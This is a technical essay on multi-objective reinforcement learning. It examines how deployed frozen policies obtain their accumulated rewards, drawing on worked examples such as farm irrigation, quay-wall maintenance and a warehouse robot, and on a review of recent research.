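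In *Offline Reinforcement Learning and Sequence Modeling for Downlink Link Adaptation*, Peri, Russo and colleagues (2024) tested versions of an agent that chooses how fast a mobile network sends data to a phone. One version aims for a preset average of future rewards, and another sets its target for each new packet from the phone's latest report on signal quality. Both still take in a history that includes past rewards. Those rewards depend on the phone's confirmation that a packet has arrived, which may come after the next packets have left. During training, the researchers therefore hid any packet whose reward would not yet have been available in a real network.

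Another substitute is a quantity the agent can measure on its own. The agent in *Scaling Vision-and-Language Navigation With Offline RL* (2024) follows written directions through a building. In training, its extra input is the true distance to the goal. In the test this distance isn't available, so the agent starts with the length of the longest route in a validation set and subtracts the distance it has walked.

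This works only if the agent is moving toward the goal. Suppose it starts 8 metres from the goal with an input of 20 and walks 3 metres in the wrong direction. The input falls to 17, as if the agent had made progress, but its true distance from the goal rises to 11 metres.

### Learning with frozen parameters

The agents above use past rewards to work out how much they still need. Others use them to find out what kind of task they are in, as Gwern's recurrent network did with its two arms. *RL²* (2016), by Duan and colleagues, and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), by Wang and colleagues, gave recurrent networks their previous action and reward as inputs. A simplified form of the update is

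$$h_{t+1}=f_\theta(h_t,\ s_{t+1},\ a_t,\ r_t)$$

where *h* is the network's memory and θ stands for its parameters. Training adjusts θ over many related tasks, and afterwards only *h* changes.

The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the first process slow learning and the second fast adaptation. In *RL²*, the memory carries over between several episodes of the same task, and training maximises their total reward. The network learns to explore early because what it finds will help in later episodes.

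A small calculation shows how a fixed rule can learn. Suppose one of two arms gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 80% and the other with a probability of 20%, and the agent doesn't know which is better. It stores in memory the odds that the left arm is better, which start at 1 to 1. Each time the left arm gives a reward, the rule multiplies the odds by 4, because a reward is four times as likely from the better arm. If the left arm gives no reward, the rule divides the odds by 4. For the right arm, it does the opposite. After two rewards from the left arm, the odds are 16 to 1, so the agent keeps choosing it. The multiplier stays at 4 throughout. A trained network's parameters can play the same part as the multiplier, and its memory the same part as the odds, though the network doesn't contain this exact rule.

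Now suppose that the reward signal fails at this point. The effect depends on what the software does:

- **It records zeros.** Two false zeros bring the odds back to 1 to 1. After that, each arm seems to fail in turn, and the agent divides its time between them. It earns 0.5 per step on average.
- **It leaves the memory unchanged.** The agent stays with the left arm, which is the better one with a probability of 16/17. It earns about 0.76 per step on average.
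- **It repeats the last reward, a 1.** The agent again stays with the left arm and earns the same, but grows ever more certain without any new evidence.

The false zeros make a frozen policy abandon a good choice, much as they did to the Q-learning agent.

The example also shows that once one of these agents has identified its task, it can often carry on without further rewards as long as the task doesn't change. By contrast, a Decision Transformer with a target of 10 has to keep counting rewards until the end of the episode.

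A transformer can adapt in a similar way by using a record of its earlier attempts as input. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. In *In-context Exploration-Exploitation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one input is always set to 1, which signals that the model should do better than in all previous episodes. The user never has to change that number, but the record must include the results of earlier episodes so that the model can distinguish the good ones from the bad.

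Language models can work like this too. A program might ask a model for code, test it, and add the code and its test score to the prompt before asking for another attempt. The model can use the scores to improve its next attempt without any change to its weights. If the program stopped adding scores, the model would have to judge its earlier attempts from the code alone.

### Inputs that the user can set once

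In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) trained a policy that receives only the state and a list of weights for the objectives. The user can change the weights to get a different trade-off without retraining the policy.

The utility function is non-linear. It measures how far each objective's average return falls short of an ideal value, multiplies each shortfall by the objective's weight, and mainly penalises the largest weighted shortfall. If the ideal is (10, 10) and the weights are equal, average returns of (6, 6) are better than (10, 1), because the largest shortfall is 4 rather than 9. The utility applies to average returns (the SER criterion) and the policy may choose actions at random, so the policy doesn't need past rewards as an input.

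On eight benchmark tasks, this method had the best average hypervolume rank among recent methods. Hypervolume measures how good and how varied a set of trade-offs is. But the method wouldn't suit the owner of the two farms, because it couldn't use the afternoon to make up for an unlucky morning.

Nauman and colleagues' policy receives a description of the reward function, such as the weights given to a robot's speed, posture and energy use. During training, the robot acts according to one standard set of weights, but the software stores each part of the reward separately so that the algorithm can calculate what reward the same movement would have received under other weights. The network also trains on these recalculated rewards, with the matching weights as input. In tests on 23 simulated control tasks, this improved final performance on the standard reward by around 10%.

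The researchers also trained a version without the description, using 18 tasks and ten runs, and it performed worse. This version received conflicting rewards for the same action and had no input to distinguish them. Three ways of encoding the description worked about equally well. The experiment shows that the network needs a description of the current reward function, but doesn't need the rewards after training. An operator can enter the standard weights and leave them unchanged, or raise the weight on energy use to get a gentler gait.

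Some language models take a desired score in the same way. Their developers label each training answer with a rating, for example for helpfulness, and train the model to produce the answer when given the rating. Users, or the software that serves them, always ask for the highest rating. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that methods for steering text mostly assume a constant label, while the reward signal in reinforcement learning changes over time.

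The label can stay constant because it applies to the answer as a whole, and no part of the answer earns a reward while the model is writing it. If a model had to collect 10 points over a series of graded tasks and its input was the number of points still needed, someone would have to report each grade before the model started the next task.

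## Where can rewards come from after deployment?

A frozen policy that takes its accumulated reward as an input needs information about past rewards, but it doesn't need reinforcement, which means using rewards to change an agent's parameters. The controller that shares water between two farms would work equally well whether it got this information from an automatic reward signal or from a farmhand who read two dials and typed in the numbers.

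Learning requires connecting rewards with the actions that led to them, so it needs an itemised record of how much water each valve setting delivered, but that record can arrive a month later. To choose its next action, the controller needs only the total each farm has received so far, but it needs those totals before the decision. The totals can be rough as long as the errors don't change the best action. If the farms have received 8 and 2 units, an error of one unit still leaves the second farm behind.

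### Keeping count without a reward signal

If the reward is a known function of what the agent observes and does, the agent's software can calculate each reward and keep the total itself. For example, the cook who gathers fish and wood can count the fish in each catch, even though the catch depends on chance. Randomness alone therefore doesn't create a need for an outside signal. The software can't calculate the reward this way when it depends on something the agent can't observe after deployment, such as how much of a toxic substance a worker has absorbed.

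The formal definition that Vamplew and Foale use hides this difficulty. Their reward function is

$$\mathbf{R}: S\times A\times S\rightarrow\mathbb{R}^d$$

which assigns one vector of *d* rewards to each combination of a state, an action and the next state. An agent that observed every state and had a copy of this function could always work out its own total.

Their first example doesn't fit the definition, because the first reward is random even when the state, the action and the next state are the same. Describing this task requires either a random reward or a hidden state variable, such as the result of a coin toss. If the agent could see the coin, it could calculate its first reward and finish with (4, 4) in every episode without a reward signal.

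The example still works, but only because the agent can't observe what determines its reward. Vamplew and Foale also allow a proxy in place of the reward signal, and a reward calculated from observed states would count as one. Designers therefore have to check, for each objective, whether the deployed agent could calculate the reward or would need someone to measure it.

### Games, markets and robots

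Games and simulators can supply rewards after deployment because they still run the program used in training. The developers of a racing game, for example, only have to leave the scoring code on in the released version. Vamplew and Foale put online financial trading in the same group, since it too is mainly digital. Digital rewards can still arrive late, as clicks on LinkedIn's notifications do.

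Rewards are harder to provide for robots after deployment. Developers of conventional robots can leave the thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers in the laboratory once training ends. A robot that takes its accumulated reward as an input still needs these sensors or a replacement, and Vamplew and Foale warn that this may make the approach infeasible. Suppose a robot pours soup for two people, and its owner judges it by the emptier bowl. If the developers measured the soup with a thermal camera during training, the household would also need a way to measure it, such as a kitchen scale under each bowl.

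Some of this equipment measures things that the robot's own cameras also capture. An open door looks different from a closed one, but a formula that turns an image into a score is hard to write, so developers attach an accelerometer. A learned model may be able to compute the score from the image instead. It can help much less when the images don't contain the information, as when the reward depends on the weight of a closed box.

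Policies trained in simulation have a related problem. A simulator can calculate rewards from internal variables that no sensor on the real machine measures. For example, it might penalize a peach-packing gripper according to the exact pressure on each fruit. If the customer accepts a box only when its total bruising stays below a limit, the real gripper needs to track the damage it has already done. Its makers could add pressure sensors or train it from the start on something it can measure, such as motor current. The second option is cheaper, but if motor current is a poor guide to bruising, the gripper will learn to optimize the wrong quantity.

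### Amsterdam's quay walls

Even within one application, one objective may be easy to track and another nearly impossible. *Deep Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Utility-Based Infrastructural Maintenance Optimization* (van Remmerden, Kenter and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent trained to plan 50 years of maintenance for simulated structures, some based on Amsterdam's historic quay walls. Each year, the agent decides whether to repair, replace or leave each wooden component, and whether to inspect the whole wall.

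The first reward is the year's cost, with a minus sign. The second is log(1 − ρ*ₜ*), where ρ*ₜ* is the probability that the wall collapses that year. The logarithm lets yearly risks add up correctly, because the sum gives the probability of a collapse at any time in the period:

$$P=1-\exp\left(\sum_t\log(1-\rho_t)\right)$$

One of the two utility functions rewards low cost but adds heavy penalties for risk. If *C* is the total cost, measured in multiples of the price of replacing every component once, the agent tries to minimise

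- *C*, if *P* is at most 10%;
- 3(*C* + 1), if *P* is above 10% but at most 20%;
- 5(*C* + 2), if *P* is higher.

The researchers use the ESR criterion because no single wall should collapse, even if walls are safe on average. The policy therefore takes the accumulated cost and accumulated log-probability as inputs, along with the year and an estimate of each component's condition.

The city could easily track the cost. In the model, every action has a fixed price, and in reality there would be invoices. The collapse risk depends on how many components have reached the worst of five possible conditions, and the city usually can't see that:

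| Work done that year | What the agent learns about the components |
|---|---|
| None | whether each is in one of the two best or three worst conditions |
| Repair or replacement of one component | exact condition of that component, rough condition of the others |
| Inspection of the whole wall | exact condition of all components |

Even a full inspection can leave the time of a failure uncertain. Suppose an inspection in year 10 finds a failed group of beams that was sound in year 1, and that such a failure adds a 1% risk of collapse each year. If the beams failed a year ago, the accumulated risk is 1%. If they failed nine years ago, it is 1 − 0.99⁹ = 8.6%, close to the 10% limit. The wall is still standing in both cases, so its survival hardly helps to show when the beams failed.

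The simulator doesn't have this problem, because it calculates each year's risk from the components' true condition. It adds that risk to the running total that the policy receives, so a sudden change in the total can reveal a failed component without an inspection. In tests of 5,000 simulated episodes each, the trained policy beat every rule-based plan in five of six combinations of structure and utility function. On the standard quay wall with the utility function above, the policy spent an average of 0.93 times the replacement cost, compared with 1.48 for the best rule-based plan. Its average probability of collapse was higher, at 2.8% compared with 1.0%. The rule-based plans didn't use the running total and decided when to act from a fixed schedule or from what they could observe. Some of the policy's advantage may therefore come from information that the city wouldn't have.

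The city would have to replace the second total with an estimate to use such a policy. The software already keeps a probability for each possible condition of every component, so it could average the collapse risk over those conditions. Once *P* passes the upper limit of 20%, additional risk no longer affects the utility, and the agent gains only by spending less. Near this limit, an estimate that was too high could lead the agent to stop maintaining a wall that was still worth protecting.

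### Rewards that exist but go unseen

The simulated quay wall generates a risk each year whether or not anyone sees it. It therefore resembles the monitored Markov decision process, the model with the robot that spills water while its owner is out. As Mohammedalamen and Bowling describe that model, the monitor has states, actions and a reward *r*ᴹ of its own. The agent's goal includes this reward as well as the environment's reward *r*ᴱ, even when *r*ᴱ is hidden:

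$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\left(r^E_t+r^M_t\right)\right]$$

The monitor's reward *r*ᴹ is often a cost, such as the price of asking a person for feedback.

Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling (2025) argue in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* that such models are worth studying partly because rewards may be inaccessible during deployment. The research is still mainly about learning. If an agent never sees any reward, it can't learn which policy is best, and researchers call the problem hopeless. Partial monitoring can be enough if the unmonitored part of the task resembles the rest. In another version of their plant-watering task, Mohammedalamen and Bowling let the robot see rewards only in the left half of the room. Using its reward model, the robot watered plants properly on both sides, but in a further version it also wrongly watered cacti that grew only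 on the unmonitored side.

Frequent rewards don't help if the important ones stay hidden. In one version of the corridor with two coins, Parisi and colleagues add a penalty at each empty tile that grows with the distance from the large coin. The agent always sees these penalties, but it sees a coin's value only after pressing the button. An optimistic learner, which assumes unseen rewards are high, still takes the small coin because it is closer, so taking it ends the penalties sooner. A running total can have the same weakness, since a perfect meter on only one of the two farms doesn't show which farm is behind.

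The formula above adds up a single reward, so a trained agent gains nothing from seeing its past rewards and has no reason to give up reward for monitoring. With a non-linear utility, the agent can benefit from seeing them. In Vamplew and Foale's two-step example, where the utility is the smaller of the two objectives' totals, an agent that doesn't see its first reward averages a utility of 2. If it could give up 0.2 on each objective to see that reward, it would finish every episode with totals of (3.8, 3.8) and a utility of 3.8. Giving up any amount below 2 on each objective would be worthwhile. If the utility were the sum of the two totals, the agent would get 8 without seeing the reward and 7.6 if it gave up 0.2 on each objective to see it.

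So an agent with a non-linear utility may have to keep asking for feedback long after training, and its designers could teach it when to ask. For example, the controller for the two farms might send someone to read the meters only when the farms' estimated totals are close.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that when some rewards can never be seen, their method converges to a minimax-optimal policy, meaning one with the best guaranteed result if the unseen rewards are as bad as they could be. This pessimism makes an agent avoid actions whose consequences it can't check, but it doesn't make the agent careful when it estimates its past rewards. If one farm has received 6 units of water and another has received 3, and the first farm's meter then fails, a controller that assumes the first farm has received nothing will send more water there, even though the second farm is the one that is short.

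### Teams that share their totals

One agent can also see a reward that is hidden from another. *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-objective Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning using Expected Utility* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2026) studies several agents that work together and share a single utility, the product of the team's totals for each objective. In its example, power plants supply different districts of a city. Every district needs enough power every day, not just on average over many days, so the paper uses ESR.

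At first, each agent learned its own policy with EUPG, a method from Roijers and colleagues. Each agent's input was its history of observations and the whole team's accumulated reward. This worked well in a task where three agents had to make nine deliveries to three types of household. Three deliveries to each type, or (3, 3, 3), has a utility of 27, while (4, 3, 2) has 24 and (4, 4, 1) has 16. The agents averaged about 25 even with discounting, so they must have reached the balanced result at least some of the time.

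But these policies can't run on separate machines without further help. During training, a central computer can add up everyone's rewards. In decentralised execution, where each agent acts on what it observes itself, an agent may know what it has collected but not what the others have. Chouaki and colleagues therefore let agents exchange their totals when they are close enough to observe one another:

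1. At the start of an episode, each agent sets its own totals, and its record of every teammate's totals, to zero.
2. Before acting, it adds its own totals to those it has on record for its teammates. The policy receives this estimate of the team's total as an input.
3. After acting, it updates its own totals, sends them to every agent within range, and records the totals it receives in return.
4. During training, the learning rule updates each policy at the end of the episode using the team's actual rewards.

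The first three steps provide information and continue after deployment, while the fourth provides reinforcement and can stop when training ends. Even then, each agent has to measure its own contribution, so the method still needs rewards even though it doesn't need a central count.

An outdated record can still lead to a bad choice. Suppose that agent A has delivered (2, 0), agent B (0, 1) and agent C (0, 2). The team's total is (2, 3), so A should make its next delivery to the first type of household, which would raise the product to 3 × 3 = 9, while a delivery to the second type would raise it to 2 × 4 = 8. But if A last met C at the start of the episode, its estimate of the total is (2, 1). It expects a product of 3 × 1 = 3 from the first type and 2 × 2 = 4 from the second, so it chooses the second. When A next meets C, a single message with C's totals corrects the estimate.

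To test the method, the researchers compared three variants on a task where two agents gather three kinds of resources and the rewards are partly random. They trained each variant for about ten million steps:

- Agents that received the team's true total performed best.
- Agents that estimated it from exchanged totals came second.
- Agents that received no accumulated reward came last.

The ranking suggests that knowing the team's total is valuable and that messages can provide much of this information. Chouaki and colleagues explain that one agent needs to know which resource is available, so the team's total is especially useful in this task. They didn't train a policy with the true total and then test it without that total, so the results don't show how badly such a policy would fail in use. They also didn't test agents that receive only their own totals and don't communicate.

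Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues had tried that variant a year earlier. Their short abstract, *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-agent Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return* (2025), reported that agents using only their own totals were more efficient than agents using the team's total, and equally fair. In that task, agents delivered supplies to households, and they could balance the team's result by each balancing their own deliveries. If each of three agents delivers (1, 1, 1), the team reaches (3, 3, 3) without anyone counting the others' deliveries. In the later task, an agent couldn't balance the team's result by balancing its own, which may explain why the ranking was different. The researchers conjecture that agents must communicate to learn the best policy when rewards are random.

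Exchanging totals works only if the team's reward can be split into individual shares. In another of their tests, simulated walkers carry a package together, and the rewards depend on how far it travels and how much it tilts. The researchers could define individual rewards only for the resource tasks, so they didn't test exchanging totals on the walkers.

### Who noticed the problem first?

In an April 2026 note, Vamplew and Foale wrote that the need for rewards after deployment "has not previously been reported" in research on multi-objective agents. They cite Chouaki and colleagues' 2025 abstract as one of several works that concentrate on performance during learning. But in that abstract, Chouaki and colleagues had already named reliance on the team's accumulated rewards as a key limitation, because they are "often unavailable during execution", and proposed a way around it. The full paper,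 which includes the exchange of totals, appeared in May 2026.

Their claim is therefore too broad, although the two groups describe different problems. Chouaki and colleagues attribute the missing information to splitting control among several agents, each of which can still count its own rewards. Vamplew and Foale point out that a single agent can lose access to its own rewards, and that this distinguishes it from a conventional agent with a frozen policy. They appear to have been the first to state that general consequence, but not the first to notice that a deployed policy might lack the accumulated reward it needs.

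## Can a learned reward model replace the real rewards?

A learned reward model can replace missing rewards only to the extent that they can be inferred from the agent's observations. Vamplew and Foale consider such a model the most viable option when it is hard to keep supplying rewards after deployment. But a policy trained on true rewards may do badly when it receives predicted rewards instead.

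### Copying the reward signal

During training, developers have both the true rewards and the observations that the agent will still have later. They can build the model in three steps:

1. They record each transition (the state, the action and the next state) together with the reward vector that followed.
2. They fit a function **r̂** that predicts the reward vector from the transition, for example by minimising the squared error.
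3. After deployment, the software predicts a reward for each transition and adds it to the running total:

$$\hat{\mathbf r}^{acc}_{t+1}=\hat{\mathbf r}^{acc}_t+\gamma^t\,\hat{\mathbf r}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The owner of the two farms could install flow meters for one season and train a model to predict how much water is delivered, based on the valve settings and the pump's power use. The controller could then run without the meters, as long as the settings and power data provide enough information about the pressure in the pipes.

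Vamplew and Foale point out that most research on reward models deals with a harder problem than copying a true reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) covers models learned from expert demonstrations, specified goals and people's preferences between two stretches of behaviour. Designers use these sources when they have no true reward to copy, which can leave the reward ambiguous. Yu and colleagues note, for example, that several reward functions may explain the same expert behaviour.

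This ambiguity matters more for a running total than for ordinary training. Adding 0.5 to every predicted reward doesn't change which of two equally long episodes ranks higher, so preferences between such episodes can't be used to detect the error, but over 100 steps it adds 50 to the total. A model fitted to recorded rewards, rather than to preferences, learns the rewards' actual size.

### Trained on rewards, deployed on predictions

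Vamplew and Foale's second example adds another route to their two-step task. The utility is still the smaller of the two totals, and the criterion is still ESR. The agent first chooses between two routes, which we can call risky and safe. The risky route gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and the agent then chooses between left, which gives (4, 0), and right, which gives (0, 4). On the safe route, the agent can always finish with (3, 3).

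An agent that sees its first reward should take the risky route and then balance the totals, which gives a utility of 4. The transition looks the same whichever first reward the agent received, so a reward model that minimises squared error predicts the average, (2, 2).

If the developers train the policy on true rewards and then switch to predicted rewards, the agent still takes the risky route, but its recorded total is now (2, 2), an input that never occurred in training. However its network responds, the agent picks the wrong action half the time and averages a utility of 2. The developers could have the reward model output (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random so that the input is familiar, but the output would be wrong half the time and the average utility would still be 2.

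A policy trained for the case where it can't see the first reward takes the safe route instead:

| Input in training | Input in use | Route | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| true rewards | true rewards | risky | 4 |
| true rewards | predictions | risky | 2 |
| predictions | predictions | safe | 3 |

Switching to predictions causes a total loss of 2. Half of it comes from missing information, and only measuring the first reward could recover it. The other half comes from training under the wrong conditions, and the developers can avoid it by training the policy with the reward model it will use after deployment.

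Vamplew and Foale go further and advise training the policy on the model's predictions rather than the true rewards. That works in their example but can fail in others, because training uses rewards both to update the running total and to score the episode. Suppose left and right both gave a reward of (2, 2). The risky route would then end with (6, 2) or (2, 6), a utility of 2, so the safe route would still be better. But the model would predict a total of (2, 2) + (2, 2) = (4, 4), a utility of 4. A learner that scored episodes by these predictions would choose the risky route and get a utility of 2 instead of 3.

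It is safer to give the policy the predicted totals but score each episode by its true rewards, which are still available during training. Chouaki and colleagues trained their teams of agents similarly, giving the policies estimated totals as inputs.

### When an average is enough

Under SER, the average prediction can be all that the agent needs. SER applies the utility function to the average return, and replacing each reward with its average for that transition leaves the average return unchanged:

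$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\mathbf r_t\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\bar{\mathbf r}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here **r̄** is the true average reward for a transition. The algorithm that Ding and colleagues tested on Space Traders already adds up learned averages in this way, so it could run without live rewards after deployment.

Even under SER, small errors can matter. Ding and colleagues explain that a slightly wrong estimate in ordinary Q-learning leads at worst to an action that is almost as good, but when the utility has a threshold, the same error can lead to an action with very different rewards. In Space Traders, a plan must succeed at least 88% of the time, so the agent will reject a plan if it estimates a success rate of 87% when the true rate is 90%.

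Under ESR, even a perfectly accurate average can be too little. Suppose two roads lead to the same junction. The first always pays (2, 2), while the second pays (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and the agent can't see which. The predicted total is (2, 2) on either road. At the junction, the agent chooses between a final reward of (1, 1) and one of (4, 0):

| Road taken | Result of choosing (1, 1) | Result of choosing (4, 0) |
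|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 3), utility 3 | (6, 2), utility 2 |
| Second | (5, 1) or (1, 5), average utility 1 | (8, 0) or (4, 4), average utility 2 |

The agent should choose (1, 1) after the first road and (4, 0) after the second. A policy that receives only the junction and the predicted total can't distinguish the two cases. It needs the possible totals and their probabilities.

Bäuerle and Rieder (2015), in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, worked out the general form of this input for a single accumulated cost. If the cost depends partly on something hidden, the best policy uses the observed state, the current discount and a joint probability distribution:

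$$\mu_t(y,c)=P\left(\text{hidden state}=y,\ \text{accumulated cost}=c\mid\text{everything observed so far}\right)$$

The distribution has to cover the hidden state and the cost together because a new observation can change the estimate of past costs. Suppose the pressure in the farms' pipes is either high or low all day, with equal probability. An hour of watering delivers 3 units at high pressure and 1 at low pressure. After two hours, a farm has received either 6 units or 2, so the expected total is 4. The pump then gives a reading that is four times as likely at low pressure as at high pressure. The probability of low pressure rises to 80%, and the expected total for the same two hours falls to 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. A model that predicts each reward from a single transition would leave the estimate at 4.

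If the observations determine every cost, only one total is possible, so the ordinary running total is enough. Otherwise, the full distribution over hidden states and accumulated costs can be very large. Laschos, Seidel and Obermayer (2018) point out in *Multivariate Utility Optimization* that even if designers divide the accumulated cost into intervals, they need a probability for every combination of hidden state and interval. With 10 hidden states and 100 intervals, that is 1,000 numbers. For a utility that is a sum of a few exponentials, their method needs only one number per hidden state for each exponential, or 30 numbers for three exponentials.

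They also describe the common workaround of assuming that the controller somehow learns its running cost. Researchers in risk-sensitive control therefore knew well before 2026 that a single agent might be unable to observe its accumulated cost. Vamplew and Foale cite neither paper.

### How errors build up

A running total also carries every past prediction error forward. The following figures are an illustration, not measurements. If each prediction is 0.02 too high, the total is 2 too high after 100 steps without discounting. If the predictions are right on average but have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the errors partly cancel, and the typical error in the total is

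$$\sqrt{100}\times0.1=1$$

The constant error is a fifth the size of the random one at each step, but after 100 steps its total is twice as large. After 400 steps, the constant error totals 8 and the random error totals 2.

Occasional true readings limit both errors. If someone reads the meters every 25 steps and corrects the total, neither error exceeds about 0.5 before the next reading. The meters must record the total delivered, because a meter that shows only the current flow would not reveal what the controller had missed.

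A real model's errors are often correlated, because it tends to make the same mistake in similar situations. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mining robot that can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. The robot estimates a 30% chance that a certain spot contains gold. If its software treats every dig there as an independent chance, the estimated probability that the robot has found gold rises to 51% after two digs and 97% after ten (1 − 0.7*ᵏ* after *k* digs). The true probability is still 30%, because the spot either contains gold or doesn't, however many times the robot digs.

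Li and colleagues' experiments are the closest available test of a policy that has true rewards in training and must manage without them afterwards. Their tasks use a reward machine, a diagram of stages such as "no gold yet" and "gold collected" that determines which events earn a reward. The current stage plays a part similar to accumulated reward, since it summarises what the agent needs to know about its past. The deployed agent has to infer the stage from its observations. The researchers compared three ways of doing this:

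- **Single guess:** the software decides which events have occurred and updates the stage accordingly.
- **Independent updates:** it keeps a probability for each stage but treats the errors in successive predictions as independent.
- **Prediction from history:** it estimates the probabilities of the stages directly from the whole history, usually with a neural network trained on recorded episodes and their true stages.

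Over eight runs on each of four tasks, the third method performed about as well as an agent that was told the true events. The other two sometimes failed badly. With single guesses, a simulated car often reversed through a red light, because its camera faced forward and couldn't see the light's colour. With independent updates, a cleaning robot often waited in the foyer without entering the kitchen. Each chore had a small chance of being done already, and the software compounded that chance at every step until it gave a high probability that the kitchen was clean.

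These results suggest that developers should train a model to predict the accumulated reward directly from the agent's history, instead of adding up separate predictions. They can do this because they have the true totals from training. The evidence is indirect because Li and colleagues' agents had to identify one of a limited number of stages, not estimate totals for several objectives. The researchers also warn that developers may have too little data on rare changes of stage to train an accurate model.

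Recent work also tracks a probability for each stage instead of guessing a single stage. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) learns the reward machine itself from unreliable event detectors. Its agents performed about as well as agents with handcrafted reward machines, and better than recurrent networks without a reward machine. *RM-VLM* (2026) uses a vision-language model to detect events in images and adds information about which events can occur together.

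### Unfamiliar conditions

A model can make much larger errors on things that were absent from its training data. In an experiment by Mohammedalamen and Bowling, the plant-watering robot saw rewards for ordinary plants and cacti in one half of a room. The other half gave no visible rewards and also contained new kinds of plant, so the robot had no evidence about them. It never watered two of the new kinds, but it watered another about 4.0 times per episode, roughly as often as ordinary plants, although the average was very uncertain (the 95% interval ran from 0.8 to 8.0). The researchers think it favoured that kind because the numbers representing it were the exact opposite of those for a cactus.

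Errors like this could quickly add up in a running total. If a model predicts a reward of 1 for watering a plant when the true reward is −1, the total will be 8 too high after four waterings.

To make the robot more cautious, the researchers trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. They then trained one policy to score well under the worst 5 of 10 sampled models, and another to score well under the single worst of 10. Both policies watered the favoured new plant about a fifth as often and ordinary plants 16–30% more often.

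Developers could also use disagreement among such models as a warning that a running total had become unreliable. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the total was right. In Vamplew and Foale's example, every well-trained model would predict (2, 2) for the risky route, a reward the agent never receives.

The environment can also change without looking different. If a pipe starts to leak between the pump and a farm, the valve settings and power use may stay the same while less water arrives. The model would keep adding the old amount, and only a new measurement at the farm would reveal the mistake.

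### Using the true totals only in training

True accumulated reward can help train a policy that never receives it as an input. Researchers call information available only during training "privileged", and Vamplew and Foale suggest treating accumulated reward this way. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses the two main methods for training with such information.

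The first is distillation, in which developers train a teacher policy with the privileged information, then train a student to imitate it using only what the deployed agent will observe. The second example shows how this can fail. The teacher takes the risky route, then goes left or right according to the first reward. The student copies the route but sees the teacher go left half the time and right half the time, for no reason it can observe. It averages a utility of 2, but the safe route would have given it 3.

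Cai and colleagues prove that a student can fall short of the best policy even with unlimited data, because its observations may not determine the hidden state. In their one-step example, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, the shortfall approaches 0.25 as the observations become uninformative.

They also prove that distillation can work efficiently if the previous state, the last action and the new observation always determine the current state. If the state includes accumulated reward, the agent could then work out each new total from the previous one. Distillation is therefore safest where an accurate reward model would also be possible.

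The second method gives the privileged information to the critic, the network that estimates future rewards during training. The policy receives only the observations that it will have after deployment, so it learns under the right conditions. If *h* is the observed history and **c** is the true total, an action's value to the policy is the critic's estimate averaged over the possible totals:

$$Q(h,a)=\sum_{\mathbf c}P(\mathbf c\mid h)\,U(h,\mathbf c,a)$$

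In the second example, the critic correctly estimates a utility of 0 for going left after (4, 0) and 4 for going left after (0, 4). The policy can't distinguish these cases, so going left has an expected utility of ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, and so does going right. The safe route has a utility of 3, so the policy learns to take it.

The critic needs the policy's history as well as the hidden information, because its estimate depends on what the policy will do next, which depends on what the policy has observed. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021), by Baisero and Amato, identifies fundamental problems with critics that use only the hidden state and proposes one that also uses the history. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025), by Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, shows that the critic doesn't need the whole hidden state. Any signal that depends on the state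 gives unbiased estimates of how to change the policy, and well-chosen signals matched or beat the full state in the paper's tests. The accumulated rewards might therefore be the only hidden information a critic needs.

In *Asymmetric DQN for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Baisero, Daley and Amato (2022) applied the same idea to Q-learning by adding a second value function, with access to more information, for use only in training. They tested it on five navigation tasks with 20 runs each. In two of the tasks, an agent in a corridor has to find the exit to heaven and avoid the one to hell, but only a priest elsewhere in the corridor can reveal which is which. Agents trained with the second value function learned to solve both tasks, while those trained by the standard method made little progress. In most of the five tasks, value functions given only the hidden state did no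 better than the standard method.

The priest also illustrates a weakness of distillation. A fully informed teacher would never visit the priest, so a student that imitated it wouldn't learn to. Similarly, a teacher that always knew how much water each farm had received would never send anyone to read the meters.

In principle, both methods could work with accumulated rewards. If each reward is the change in utility, a task with a non-linear utility becomes an ordinary single-reward task in which the accumulated reward is a hidden part of the state. But Vamplew and Foale mention the methods only as directions for future research, and none of the studies described here tested either on accumulated rewards with several objectives. Chouaki and colleagues came closest, but they used neither a teacher nor a better-informed critic.

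## What does it mean for safety that a deployed policy reads its own rewards?

A frozen policy that takes its accumulated reward as an input acts on the recorded total, whether or not that total is correct. Vamplew and Foale warn that if the reward sensors fail, such an agent can't keep following what it learned, even if its other sensors still work. A wrong total can be worse than a missing one, because the software may be unable to detect the error.

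### Lost, inflated and leftover totals

Suppose a warehouse robot works a shift of ten time slots. In each slot, it can move a crate or clear an obstacle from a walkway. The utility is the number of crates moved or the number of obstacles cleared, whichever is smaller, so the robot can't make up for blocked walkways by moving more crates. Attempts sometimes fail, so the policy needs the recorded totals. It chooses the task with the lower recorded total and moves a crate if the totals are equal. The table shows a shift in which every attempt succeeds, with crates listed first.

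| Fault | Recorded totals | True totals | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | 5 |
| Obstacle readings lost and counted as zero | (1, 0) | (1, 9) | 1 |
| Crate readings lost and counted as zero | (0, 0) | (10, 0) | 0 |
| Each cleared obstacle counted twice | (7, 6) | (7, 3) | 3 |
| Totals start at (3, 7), left over from the last shift | (10, 10) | (7, 3) | 3 |

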